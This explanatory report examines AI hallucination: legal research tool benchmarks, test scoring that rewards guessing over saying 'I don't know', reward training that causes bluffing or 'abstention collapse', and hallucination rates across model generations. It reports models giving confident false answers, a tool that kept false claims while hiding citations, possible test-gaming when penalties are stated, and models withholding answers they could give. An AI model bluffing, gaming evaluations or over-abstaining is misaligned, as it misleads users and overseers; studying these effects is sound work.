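Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing the laws of all fifty states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefits. The answer key came from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. The researchers also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped develop.

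| System | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best standard retrieval system in earlier research | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, with a corrected answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw AI found most of the relevant laws, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. On the food stamp question, it gave 20 wrong "yes" answers, some of which misread laws on deducting child support. Magesh and colleagues would have counted such answers as hallucinations because the laws they cite are real but don't support them. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws it should have found. Those errors are omissions, not inventions, so the accuracy figures are not hallucination rates.

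In a smaller test, Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI 24 questions both about all the states at once and about three states at a time. Half of its answers changed, and its accuracy was 66% with all the states at once but 83% with three at a time. Since the questions were the same, the difference must have come from how the product searched or processed the laws.

STARA prepares the documents more carefully. It records where each provision belongs in the legal code, attaches the relevant definitions and cross-references, and then uses a language model to assess whether the provision answers the question. Surveying fifty states on one question takes about 50 minutes, even with several tasks running at once, whereas vendors of the commercial products promise results in minutes.

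STARA still failed in ways that more careful reading couldn't fix. Its keyword filters removed some laws with unusual wording before they reached the model. It missed other rules because they were in regulations, which it did not search. It also retrieved a Michigan formula that was still in the state's code but applied only to benefits before October 2000.

The comparison somewhat favours STARA. Afane and colleagues fully corrected the answer key only for STARA's results, and they had to shorten the background to each question to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit. But even with the original key, STARA was about 20 percentage points more accurate than either commercial product.

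The corrections also showed that the official survey was incomplete. Of the 181 "yes" answers from STARA that the key marked wrong, 135 were right, because the government's lawyers had missed the relevant laws. An assistant that retrieved its answers from the survey would have repeated these omissions, and checking its answers against the survey would not have caught them.

Lawyers continue to report errors from commercial tools. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking an assistant whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a real case, but the case did not contain what the assistant attributed to it. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel.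 Suppliers can't rely on newer underlying models to solve this. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

### Where retrieval helps

Retrieval clearly helps when the answer is recent, or too obscure for the model to have learned reliably. LLRX describes an exam in which OpenAI's o3 applied a rule of administrative law that the Supreme Court had overturned in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. Access to current cases could have corrected this error. Retrieval should also help with questions about lower courts, since in earlier tests, models without documents hallucinated most often on questions about district courts and least often on those about the Supreme Court.

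Magesh and colleagues also found that the legal tools were most accurate on questions containing false assumptions. When they asked for a case showing that careless government action can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI explained that only intentional action can, and cited cases to support this. A document that contradicts the user gives the model a basis for correcting them.

In a randomised trial described by LLRX, 127 law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI, which uses retrieval, with OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no documents, or without AI. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those working without AI, while those using o1-preview produced more. The tools used different models, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference. In Kim and colleagues' medical tests, the benefit of search depended on the model.

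A specialised collection isn't always necessary. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three legal research products and ChatGPT with web search on about 200 questions from law firms. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, and the legal products 78% to 81%. These scores are averages that include partial credit, so 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was false. The legal products averaged 6 points higher for citing valid and relevant sources, but ChatGPT did better on questions that required the latest information.

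All four products scored higher overall than a group of lawyers working without generative AI. However, the results are a poor guide to the market as a whole. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent. Vals AI also let companies withdraw before publication.

### Checking support and declining to answer

A product can automatically check whether a cited case exists, which should catch most wholly invented ones. Checking whether the case supports the answer is much harder. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, proposes testing each important claim against its source, taking into account the jurisdiction, the date and the source's legal status. A case can contain the right sentence and still fail to support the answer, because the sentence comes from the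 losing side's argument or a higher court has since rejected it.

Researchers have begun to automate part of this work. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) describes methods that split an answer into separate claims and compare each with the retrieved text. Such a check could catch the error about Second Life but miss the overturned abortion standard, because the retrieved case did describe that standard. So the check also needs information about which rulings are still valid.

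A badly designed check can even hide an error. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool wrote the answer first and then left out citations to cases that Westlaw marks as no longer valid. If so, it kept the false statement but removed the citation that could have alerted readers to the error. It would have been safer to remove the statement as well, or to rewrite the answer from a valid source.

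Dahn considers incorrect references in otherwise correct answers fairly harmless, because a lawyer will notice them when reading the cited cases. Magesh and colleagues think a real but misleading citation may be more dangerous than an invented one, because it is harder to spot. Their argument is stronger for a lawyer in a hurry, who could detect an invented case by looking it up but would have to read a real case closely to see that the citation is misleading. Dahn also acknowledges that reading the cited sources does not always reveal that an answer is entirely wrong.

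A product should abstain when its documents don't support an answer. Casetext promised this for CoCounsel, which was supposed to answer from reliable sources or not at all. But abstaining often doesn't by itself make the remaining answers reliable. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to 62% of the questions, and its remaining answers were still no more reliable than GPT-4's. Abstention is useful only if it depends on whether the retrieved text settles the question.

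Products sometimes answer even when a search fails. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a particular law or judgment and then answered from what it had learned in training. Telling the user about the failed search is better than inventing a source, but the answer that follows is not based on a retrieved document. The graders gave some of these responses partial credit.

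## Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give a lucky guess full marks and score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is why hallucination has persisted despite years of work on reducing it. The Vals AI test rewarded guesses less, giving ChatGPT only partial credit for some answers that followed a failed search.

Most popular explanations leave out how tests score answers. The computer engineering student who wrote that a model "has to give an answer" came close to this explanation, but a language model can decline to answer. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions on SimpleQA.

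### Why guessing wins

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average:

**expected score of an answer = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p**

When a test gives no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention, a model scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts. On 3,650 birthday questions, a model that always guesses will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and it will still outrank a model that always says it doesn't know.

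Kalai and colleagues prove this whatever a model believes about the answer, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. The proof doesn't depend on where the answers come from, so it also covers assistants with retrieval. If a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better than reporting the failure.

Some examiners solved this problem for human students long ago by deducting marks for wrong answers, as in India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. The same method works for models. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, a test can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error:

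**expected score of an answer = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)**

The result is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 75%, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain.

| Confidence threshold (t) | Penalty for an error | Expected score of an answer at 60% confidence | Better policy |
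|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining and none for an error. If t is 0.75, the model in the example would earn 0.75 points for abstaining and an average of only 0.6 for answering.

### How leading tests score "I don't know"

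Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests featured on four influential leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

| Test | How it grades answers | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Comparison with the correct solution | None |
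| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or comparison with the correct answer | None |
| IFEval | Checks on whether the text follows instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Whether a software fix passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | Another language model rates the response from 1 to 10 | Some |

Even WildBench may reward bluffing. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with flaws such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could score below an answer containing a falsehood. Several of the tests also use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long wrong answers correct.

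The incentive to guess is stronger in some tests than in others. A blind guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average, whereas a random change to a computer program will almost never fix it. Blind guesses therefore earn little on SWE-bench, but a doubtful fix might still earn credit, while admitting failure earns none.

Some tests do reward abstention. HELM, a large collection of tests run from Stanford, includes questions such as whether a Christian or a Muslim seen running from a bombing planted the bomb, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. But HELM lists these on its safety leaderboard, not its main one. Researchers have also published many tests for hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that another would help much. A developer whose model abstains more might gain on that test but would lose on the nine others.

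### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing the main tests instead. Their "open-rubric" version of a test keeps the questions but adds a sentence to each explaining how errors and abstentions are scored, which a closed rubric leaves out. For a penalty of 1, the sentence could say that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With no penalty, it would tell the model to make its best guess.

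Each question should state the penalty for a wrong answer, because no single penalty suits every use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. If the penalty were hidden, a model that guesses often would win under lenient scoring and a more cautious one under strict scoring, and developers would argue about which scoring was fair. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well under both by adjusting how readily it answers.

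In February 2026 the researchers tested whether a developer who adopted a simple remedy for hallucination would gain or lose points on SimpleQA. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 questions. The remedy was to ask the model each question twice and have it judge whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it said "I don't know". The table shows the results under a closed rubric. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the scores in the paper, so rounding may put them off by about a point.

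| Model | Right / wrong / abstained | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.

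The researchers then stated the scoring in each question, offering 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With the scoring stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Stating the scoring also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude, which had been abstaining on a third of the questions, raised its accuracy from 37% to 46% when instructed to guess.

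The models still guessed far too often when errors were heavily penalised. They generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

The gain at a penalty of zero was also small, only one or two points of accuracy, and it did not come from abstaining. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a procedure that picks the better of two answers and never abstains. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can offer a model that abstains when errors are penalised and guesses when they are not, but abstaining itself still lowers accuracy. The experiment was also limited to short factual questions, where it is fairly easy to decide what counts as an error.

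### Two small models with similar accuracy

OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini had similar accuracy on SimpleQA but very different error rates. Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison, calling the newer model GPT-5-mini, and then ran it again with the models told to guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
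| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini leads on accuracy by 4.6 points, but GPT-5-mini makes so many fewer errors that deducting even a tenth of a point for each one would put it ahead. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini leads on accuracy too.

In the second run, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its accuracy rose by less than 6 points. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were therefore wrong, so most of its earlier abstentions had prevented errors.

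### How the incentive gets into training

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests contribute to hallucinations only indirectly, because developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and the version they release. This is plausible, but the researchers do not measure the effect.

Developers can also build the same incentive into post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model answers questions, a program or another model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the scoring counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, the model learns to guess. Human ratings may have a similar effect. In their survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), Mohsin, Umer and colleagues argue that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their ratings learns to bluff. They cite other work for this claim and did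 not test it themselves.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *TruthRL*, where they trained the same models with different scoring. Their method has the model answer each question several times and favours the answers that score above their average. Suppose one of two answers is false and the other is "I don't know". If both score −1, neither beats the average and the model learns nothing from the pair. If "I don't know" scores 0 instead, training makes it more likely. If the other answer had been right, it would have scored 1, and training would have favoured answering.

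The table gives the average results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on four sets of factual questions without retrieval.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning: right 1, anything else −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning: right 1, abstention 0, wrong −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Imitating examples, with "I don't know" for questions the model never got right | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |

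Changing the score for abstention from −1 to 0 cut wrong answers by more than two thirds. Since the two versions differed only in scoring, this is strong evidence that rewards can produce or prevent guessing, at least in a small model. A leaderboard based on accuracy would still rank the version with 63.3% wrong answers first.

With retrieved documents in its input, the model whose training scored answers only as right or wrong still gave false answers to 47.7% of the questions, compared with 18.8% for the model that could abstain without penalty. The first model was again more accurate, at 52.2% against 44.4%. A company that buys document search for an assistant trained to guess may therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

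Other experiments vary the credit for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an openly uncertain answer the same full point as a correct one. By the formula, a model should then abstain unless it is certain. But the training also penalised departures from the model's original behaviour, and with a moderate penalty the model kept its accuracy and abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

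### Training that ends in silence

Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes "abstention collapse" in models trained with the same scores of 1, 0 and −1 that worked for Wei and colleagues. Early in training, many groups of answers contain only errors and abstentions, so the model keeps learning to abstain. Once all its answers to a question are abstentions, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing more from them.

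A developer might not notice that a model is learning to stop answering. A model that answers every question and is right 30% of the time, gaining 1 point for each right answer and losing 3 for each wrong one, averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points per question. If it gradually stops answering, its average rises to 0, and the graph of its training looks like steady improvement.

Developers normally penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which should pull it back towards answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically why this safeguard may fail. In their analysis, the pull fades as the model answers less often, and so does the reward for good answers, so the model can keep declining to answer for a very long time. In their experiments, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion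 weights stopped answering questions it could still solve.

They also found that a common way of rescaling scores can erase the intended penalty. When a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, the rescaling keeps only the sign of the answer's score. A penalty of 4.5, meant to set the threshold at 82%, then works like a penalty of 1, which sets it at 50%. The model would guess more readily than the developer planned in the few cases where it answers at all.

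The theorem covers simplified models, and an ordinary language model does not meet all its conditions. Wei and colleagues' model also kept answering about half the questions. So collapse is a risk developers need to watch for, and the share of questions answered is a better warning sign than the average score.

Researchers have proposed two ways to avoid it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the credit for abstaining separately for each question. Abstaining earns 0.2 points if the model can answer the question 80% of the time, and 0.9 if it can answer 10% of the time. The method also reduces this credit when the model abstains more often than the difficulty of the questions justifies.

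Che and colleagues would instead take the choice to abstain out of training. Their model always answers and states its confidence, and the product hides any answer below a threshold. Training rewards right answers and also scores the stated confidence, c:

**confidence score = 1 − (outcome − c)²**

The model's score is 1 minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.76 if it states 60% confidence but only 0.67 if it states 90%, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its score. In the researchers' tests, training with this score increased accuracy, calibration and the number of questions answered. It would also let a hospital and a quiz company set different confidence thresholds for the same model, provided that its stated confidence stayed accurate on their questions.

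### Objections to blaming the tests

Base models make errors before anyone has rewarded them for guessing, so scoring can't be the original cause. Kalai and colleagues attribute the first errors to pretraining and use scoring to explain why post-training doesn't remove more of them. Penalties for wrong answers also do little to stop a model from repeating a falsehood it learned from many web pages, because a model that is 95% confident will answer even when a wrong answer loses 9 points.

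Users may dislike a model that often declines to answer. GPT-5-mini abstained on nearly two thirds of the SimpleQA questions, and few people would keep using an assistant that did this in ordinary conversation. None of these experiments measured which version users preferred, so we don't know how much business abstention would lose. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can also express doubt by saying "sometime in autumn" instead of naming a date, leaving out a doubtful detail, or asking what the user means. Their scoring doesn't yet give credit for these, and a model trained on answers graded only as right, wrong or "I don't know" might not learn them.

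Developers could also game the penalties. A model that never answers scores zero, which beat all four leading models at a penalty of 3. Testing at several stated penalties deals with this, because that model would come last when the penalty is zero. It is harder to rule out a model that is careful only when the question mentions a penalty. One added sentence raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 21% to 77%, so a model could plausibly do well on open-rubric tests but guess freely when a user simply asks a question. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, since people rarely state how confident they want the model to be. An open-rubric score is therefore best read alongside the error rate on plain questions.

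### What a buyer can measure

An organisation choosing an assistant doesn't have to wait for the leaderboards to change. It can give each supplier's product the same questions from its own work and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Suppose two products each answer 200 questions:

| Product | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
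|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 36 | 4 | 160 | 52 |
| B | 140 | 10 | 50 | 140 | 110 |

Product A is more accurate, but B comes out ahead if one unnoticed error does as much harm as three right answers do good, which is a penalty of 3. These figures are invented, and each buyer has to estimate their own penalty. When someone will check the output, as when collecting ideas, an error may do almost no harm, and A would be the better choice. For drug doses, even a penalty of 9 may be too low. If buyers can't settle on a penalty, it helps to calculate where the ranking changes. Here B is ahead at any penalty above about 0.8.

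Some of the questions should have no answer, such as one about a clause the contract doesn't contain. A response to these should count as right only if it abstains or corrects the question. Staff should first ask everything in their usual words, without mentioning penalties, because that is how they will use the product. The buyer can then repeat the test with a standing instruction such as "answer only if you are at least 75% confident" and see whether errors fall.

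Testers can also ask the product to guess at a sample of the questions it declined. If most of the guesses are wrong, as GPT-5-mini's were, the abstentions were useful. If many are right, the product is withholding answers staff could have used, and a lower threshold may suit them better.

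## The belief that newer models will end the problem

Testing suppliers' products takes effort, and a buyer who expects the next model to stop hallucinating has little reason to bother. The strong form of this belief is that hallucination is an early problem the technology will outgrow, which is roughly how the engineers in Liu and Lin's interviews saw it. The weak form is only that each generation hallucinates less than the one before. There is good evidence that the leading models now give fewer false answers than those of 2025. But this is mostly because they know more in some cases and guess less in others, and a firm that waits can't choose which improvement it will get.

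### Separating knowledge from guessing

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge and guessing separately (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones, and the researchers used leading models to make sure the rest were hard. One question is how much heat a ton of coal coke produces, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8 million Btu, while 25 counts as partly right and 28.0 as wrong.

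The models have no documents or search tools. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The test then reports accuracy and a hallucination rate:

**hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)**

The rate therefore covers only the questions that the model failed to get right, and shows how often it gave a wrong answer to these instead of abstaining. It is usually much higher than the error rate, which covers all questions. The two are related as follows:

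**error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)**

A model can lead on knowledge and still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer 570 correctly and about 370 wrongly, and abstain or be partly right on about 60. The hallucination rate is the 370 wrong answers as a share of the 430 questions it didn't get right. As a share of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, they come to about 39%.

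Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of 50%. Gemini is the more useful comparison with GPT-5.5, because its published scores imply an accuracy of about 55%, nearly the same as GPT-5.5's. Gemini would give only about 220 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. Nearly all the difference in errors between the two models therefore came from how often they guessed.

These percentages don't predict how often an assistant will mislead someone at work, because the questions are much harder than most everyday ones and many products can search the web.

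### How the rates have changed

The best-known evidence against this belief came in April 2025, in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the technical report released with the models. It included results on PersonQA, OpenAI's own test of facts about people. The older o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 16%. The figures were 59% and 33% for o3, and 36% and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones, and that understanding why would take more research.

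If both figures are shares of all questions, o1 declined to answer 37% of them and o3 only 8%. The newer model answered more questions correctly but was also much more likely to guess. By Artificial Analysis's formula, the hallucination rate rose from about 30% for o1 to 80% for o3.

OpenAI's later models did not improve steadily. GPT-5-mini abstained on more than half of the SimpleQA questions, while o4-mini had answered almost all of them. But on AA-Omniscience the full-sized GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, which rose to 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate then fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra's accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the model must have given at least 44% fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.6 Sol.

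The table compares models on the first version of the test. The formula gives the last column, and the figures marked "about" are worked out from the models' overall scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 55% | 50% | 22% |
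| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | about 49% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% |

The last column supports the weak form of the belief, because each company's newest model in the table gave far fewer wrong answers than its oldest. OpenAI's improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 came entirely from greater knowledge, since the newer model was slightly more likely to guess when it lacked the answer. Google's improvement came almost entirely from less guessing. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports figures for Gemini 3 Pro which show that it already had nearly as much knowledge as its successor.

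Claude Fable 5.1 is an exception to the trend. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it set a record for accuracy but also attempted more questions. Compared with Fable 5, it gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions, so its overall score did not change.

The laboratories' own figures are harder to use. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra listed its hallucination rate as 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours, and then changed them back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, but at such low rates a few points can double or halve the result. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of questions in the test.

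OpenAI's figures and Artificial Analysis's independent test both show that Astra hallucinated much less than its predecessor, but they put its rate at 4.2% and 51% respectively. The two tests use different questions, and Artificial Analysis calculates wrong answers as a share of only the questions that the model failed to get right. Buyers can't compare suppliers' hallucination rates without knowing how each was measured.

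### The models of late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience, so results on the new version, 1.1, are not directly comparable with those in the table. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 4%, and its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives much higher rates for OpenAI's November models, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra ranked second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

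Google's results are the best evidence that a new generation can nearly stop guessing. Within about a year, the hallucination rate of its leading models fell from 88% to 11% or less, a drop far too large for the new questions to explain. But the models still failed to answer many questions correctly. Carbon's scores imply that it was right on about 59% of the questions, wrong on about 5%, and abstained or was partly right on the rest. Argon's overall score implies that it was right on at most about half.

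On the same version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly. Carbon has the higher overall score because the test deducts one point for each wrong answer. If the penalty were below about half a point, Fable 5.1 would score higher.

These differences between models of the same period count against the belief that hallucination will fade as the technology matures. Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra came out within a month of each other, and both are near the top of general rankings. If age were the main cause, their hallucination rates should be similar. Kalai and colleagues' account, in which the way answers are scored teaches a model whether to guess, fits the differences better, but Google and OpenAI have not published enough about how they trained these models to confirm it.

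### Can accuracy alone solve the problem?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that rising accuracy will eliminate hallucination. A model that was always right would never hallucinate, but no model can always be right, because some questions, such as those about unpublished birthdays, have answers that no source contains.

Even without such questions, accuracy would have to be very high. If a firm wants wrong answers to no more than 1% of all questions, a model that guesses as often as GPT-5.5 would need to get 98.8% of them right. A model with Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate would need only 91%, because it would abstain on most of the rest.

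The argument is weaker for a narrow product. If customers only ask about 300 items in a catalogue, a model could learn or look up every answer, and accuracy could come close to 100%. But customers will also ask about items the firm doesn't sell, and then the model's tendency to guess matters again.

### Do only larger models avoid hallucination?

OpenAI also rejects the claim that only larger models are intelligent enough to avoid hallucination. It gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply respond that it has none, while a model with some knowledge has to work out how confident to be in its answer.

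This seems at odds with what OpenAI wrote about PersonQA only a few months earlier, when it called o4-mini's poor result expected because smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. Both statements can be true. There are more questions a small model can't answer, but it can abstain instead of guessing. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, and it guessed far less often than o4-mini.

*AA-Omniscience* supports the same distinction between how much a model knows and how often it guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) generally observes a strong relationship between size and accuracy among models whose weights are public, but in its September 2026 results a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues also found that general intelligence did not reliably predict a low rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on general tests but guessed often,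 whereas the older Llama 3.1 405B was weaker in general but more reliable about facts.

A low hallucination rate doesn't make a small model a good source of facts, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of only 26%, but it answered just 16% of the questions correctly and gave more wrong answers than right ones. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. It would also have ranked fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, and that rank would reflect the scoring as much as the models. The researchers suggest using cautious small models with search tools, since a model that recognises what it doesn't know can look it up.

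Paying for a larger model is a reasonable way for a buyer to get more knowledge, but a poor way to get more caution.

### What waiting costs a firm

Waiting for a newer model seems to have no drawback, because the supplier does the work and the upgrade arrives anyway. Upgrades can also reduce errors. GPT-5.5 gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience than GPT-5. But a firm using GPT-5.5 in April 2026 could have cut its wrong answers by a further 40% without waiting, by switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was already on sale and about equally knowledgeable. It would have had to check that this held for its own questions.

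What matters to the firm is how many errors get past its staff:

**unnoticed errors = number of answers × error rate × share of errors that staff miss**

A more accurate model may not reduce the number of errors that reach a firm's customers if staff catch a smaller share of them. In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers a month, 10% of them are wrong, and staff miss 30% of the errors, so 30 go unnoticed. A new model halves the error rate to 5%. If staff still miss 30% of the errors, 15 go unnoticed, but if they now miss 60%, the number stays at 30. If the firm also trusts the new model enough to use it three times as often, the number rises to 90.

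There are two reasons to expect staff to miss a larger share. People check less carefully when errors are rare. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because developers find and fix the obvious ones more easily. The evidence for this second reason is only suggestive. The legal products that Magesh and colleagues tested mostly misused real cases, which is harder to spot than an invented case. Reasoning models did better in Berenstein's tests, but not when a question assumed a false claim. Users are unlikely to notice these errors because they share the assumption.

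People also give better models harder work. Artificial Analysis now tests them on projects meant to last several weeks, with thousands of source files. Longer documents give a model more chances to make an error. If each statement has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer containing 20 statements has an 18% chance of including at least one falsehood. A new model that halves the risk per statement to 0.5% would bring this down to about 10%. But if the new model writes a report containing 200 statements, the chance rises to 63%. In Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's test of legal work, a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a significant hallucination.

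An upgrade can also make a model worse in other ways. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about computer code, because it was more likely to leave out important facts. Omissions aren't hallucinations, but a firm that had stopped testing after the previous version wouldn't know to expect them.

A firm also cannot rely on choosing the top-ranked model. Artificial Analysis's main index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and only 5% to avoiding hallucination, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. At that weight, cutting a model's hallucination rate by 50 percentage points would raise its overall score by only 2.5 points. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above Gemini 4 Carbon despite a hallucination rate about five times as high.

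Waiting for a newer model makes the most sense when a firm hasn't yet given the task to a model, today's models know too little to do it, and an unnoticed error would be expensive. The firm loses only time, and can try the same set of questions on each new release. Waiting makes much less sense for an assistant that is already answering customers, because it will keep making errors in the meantime.

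## The belief that models cannot tell when they are guessing

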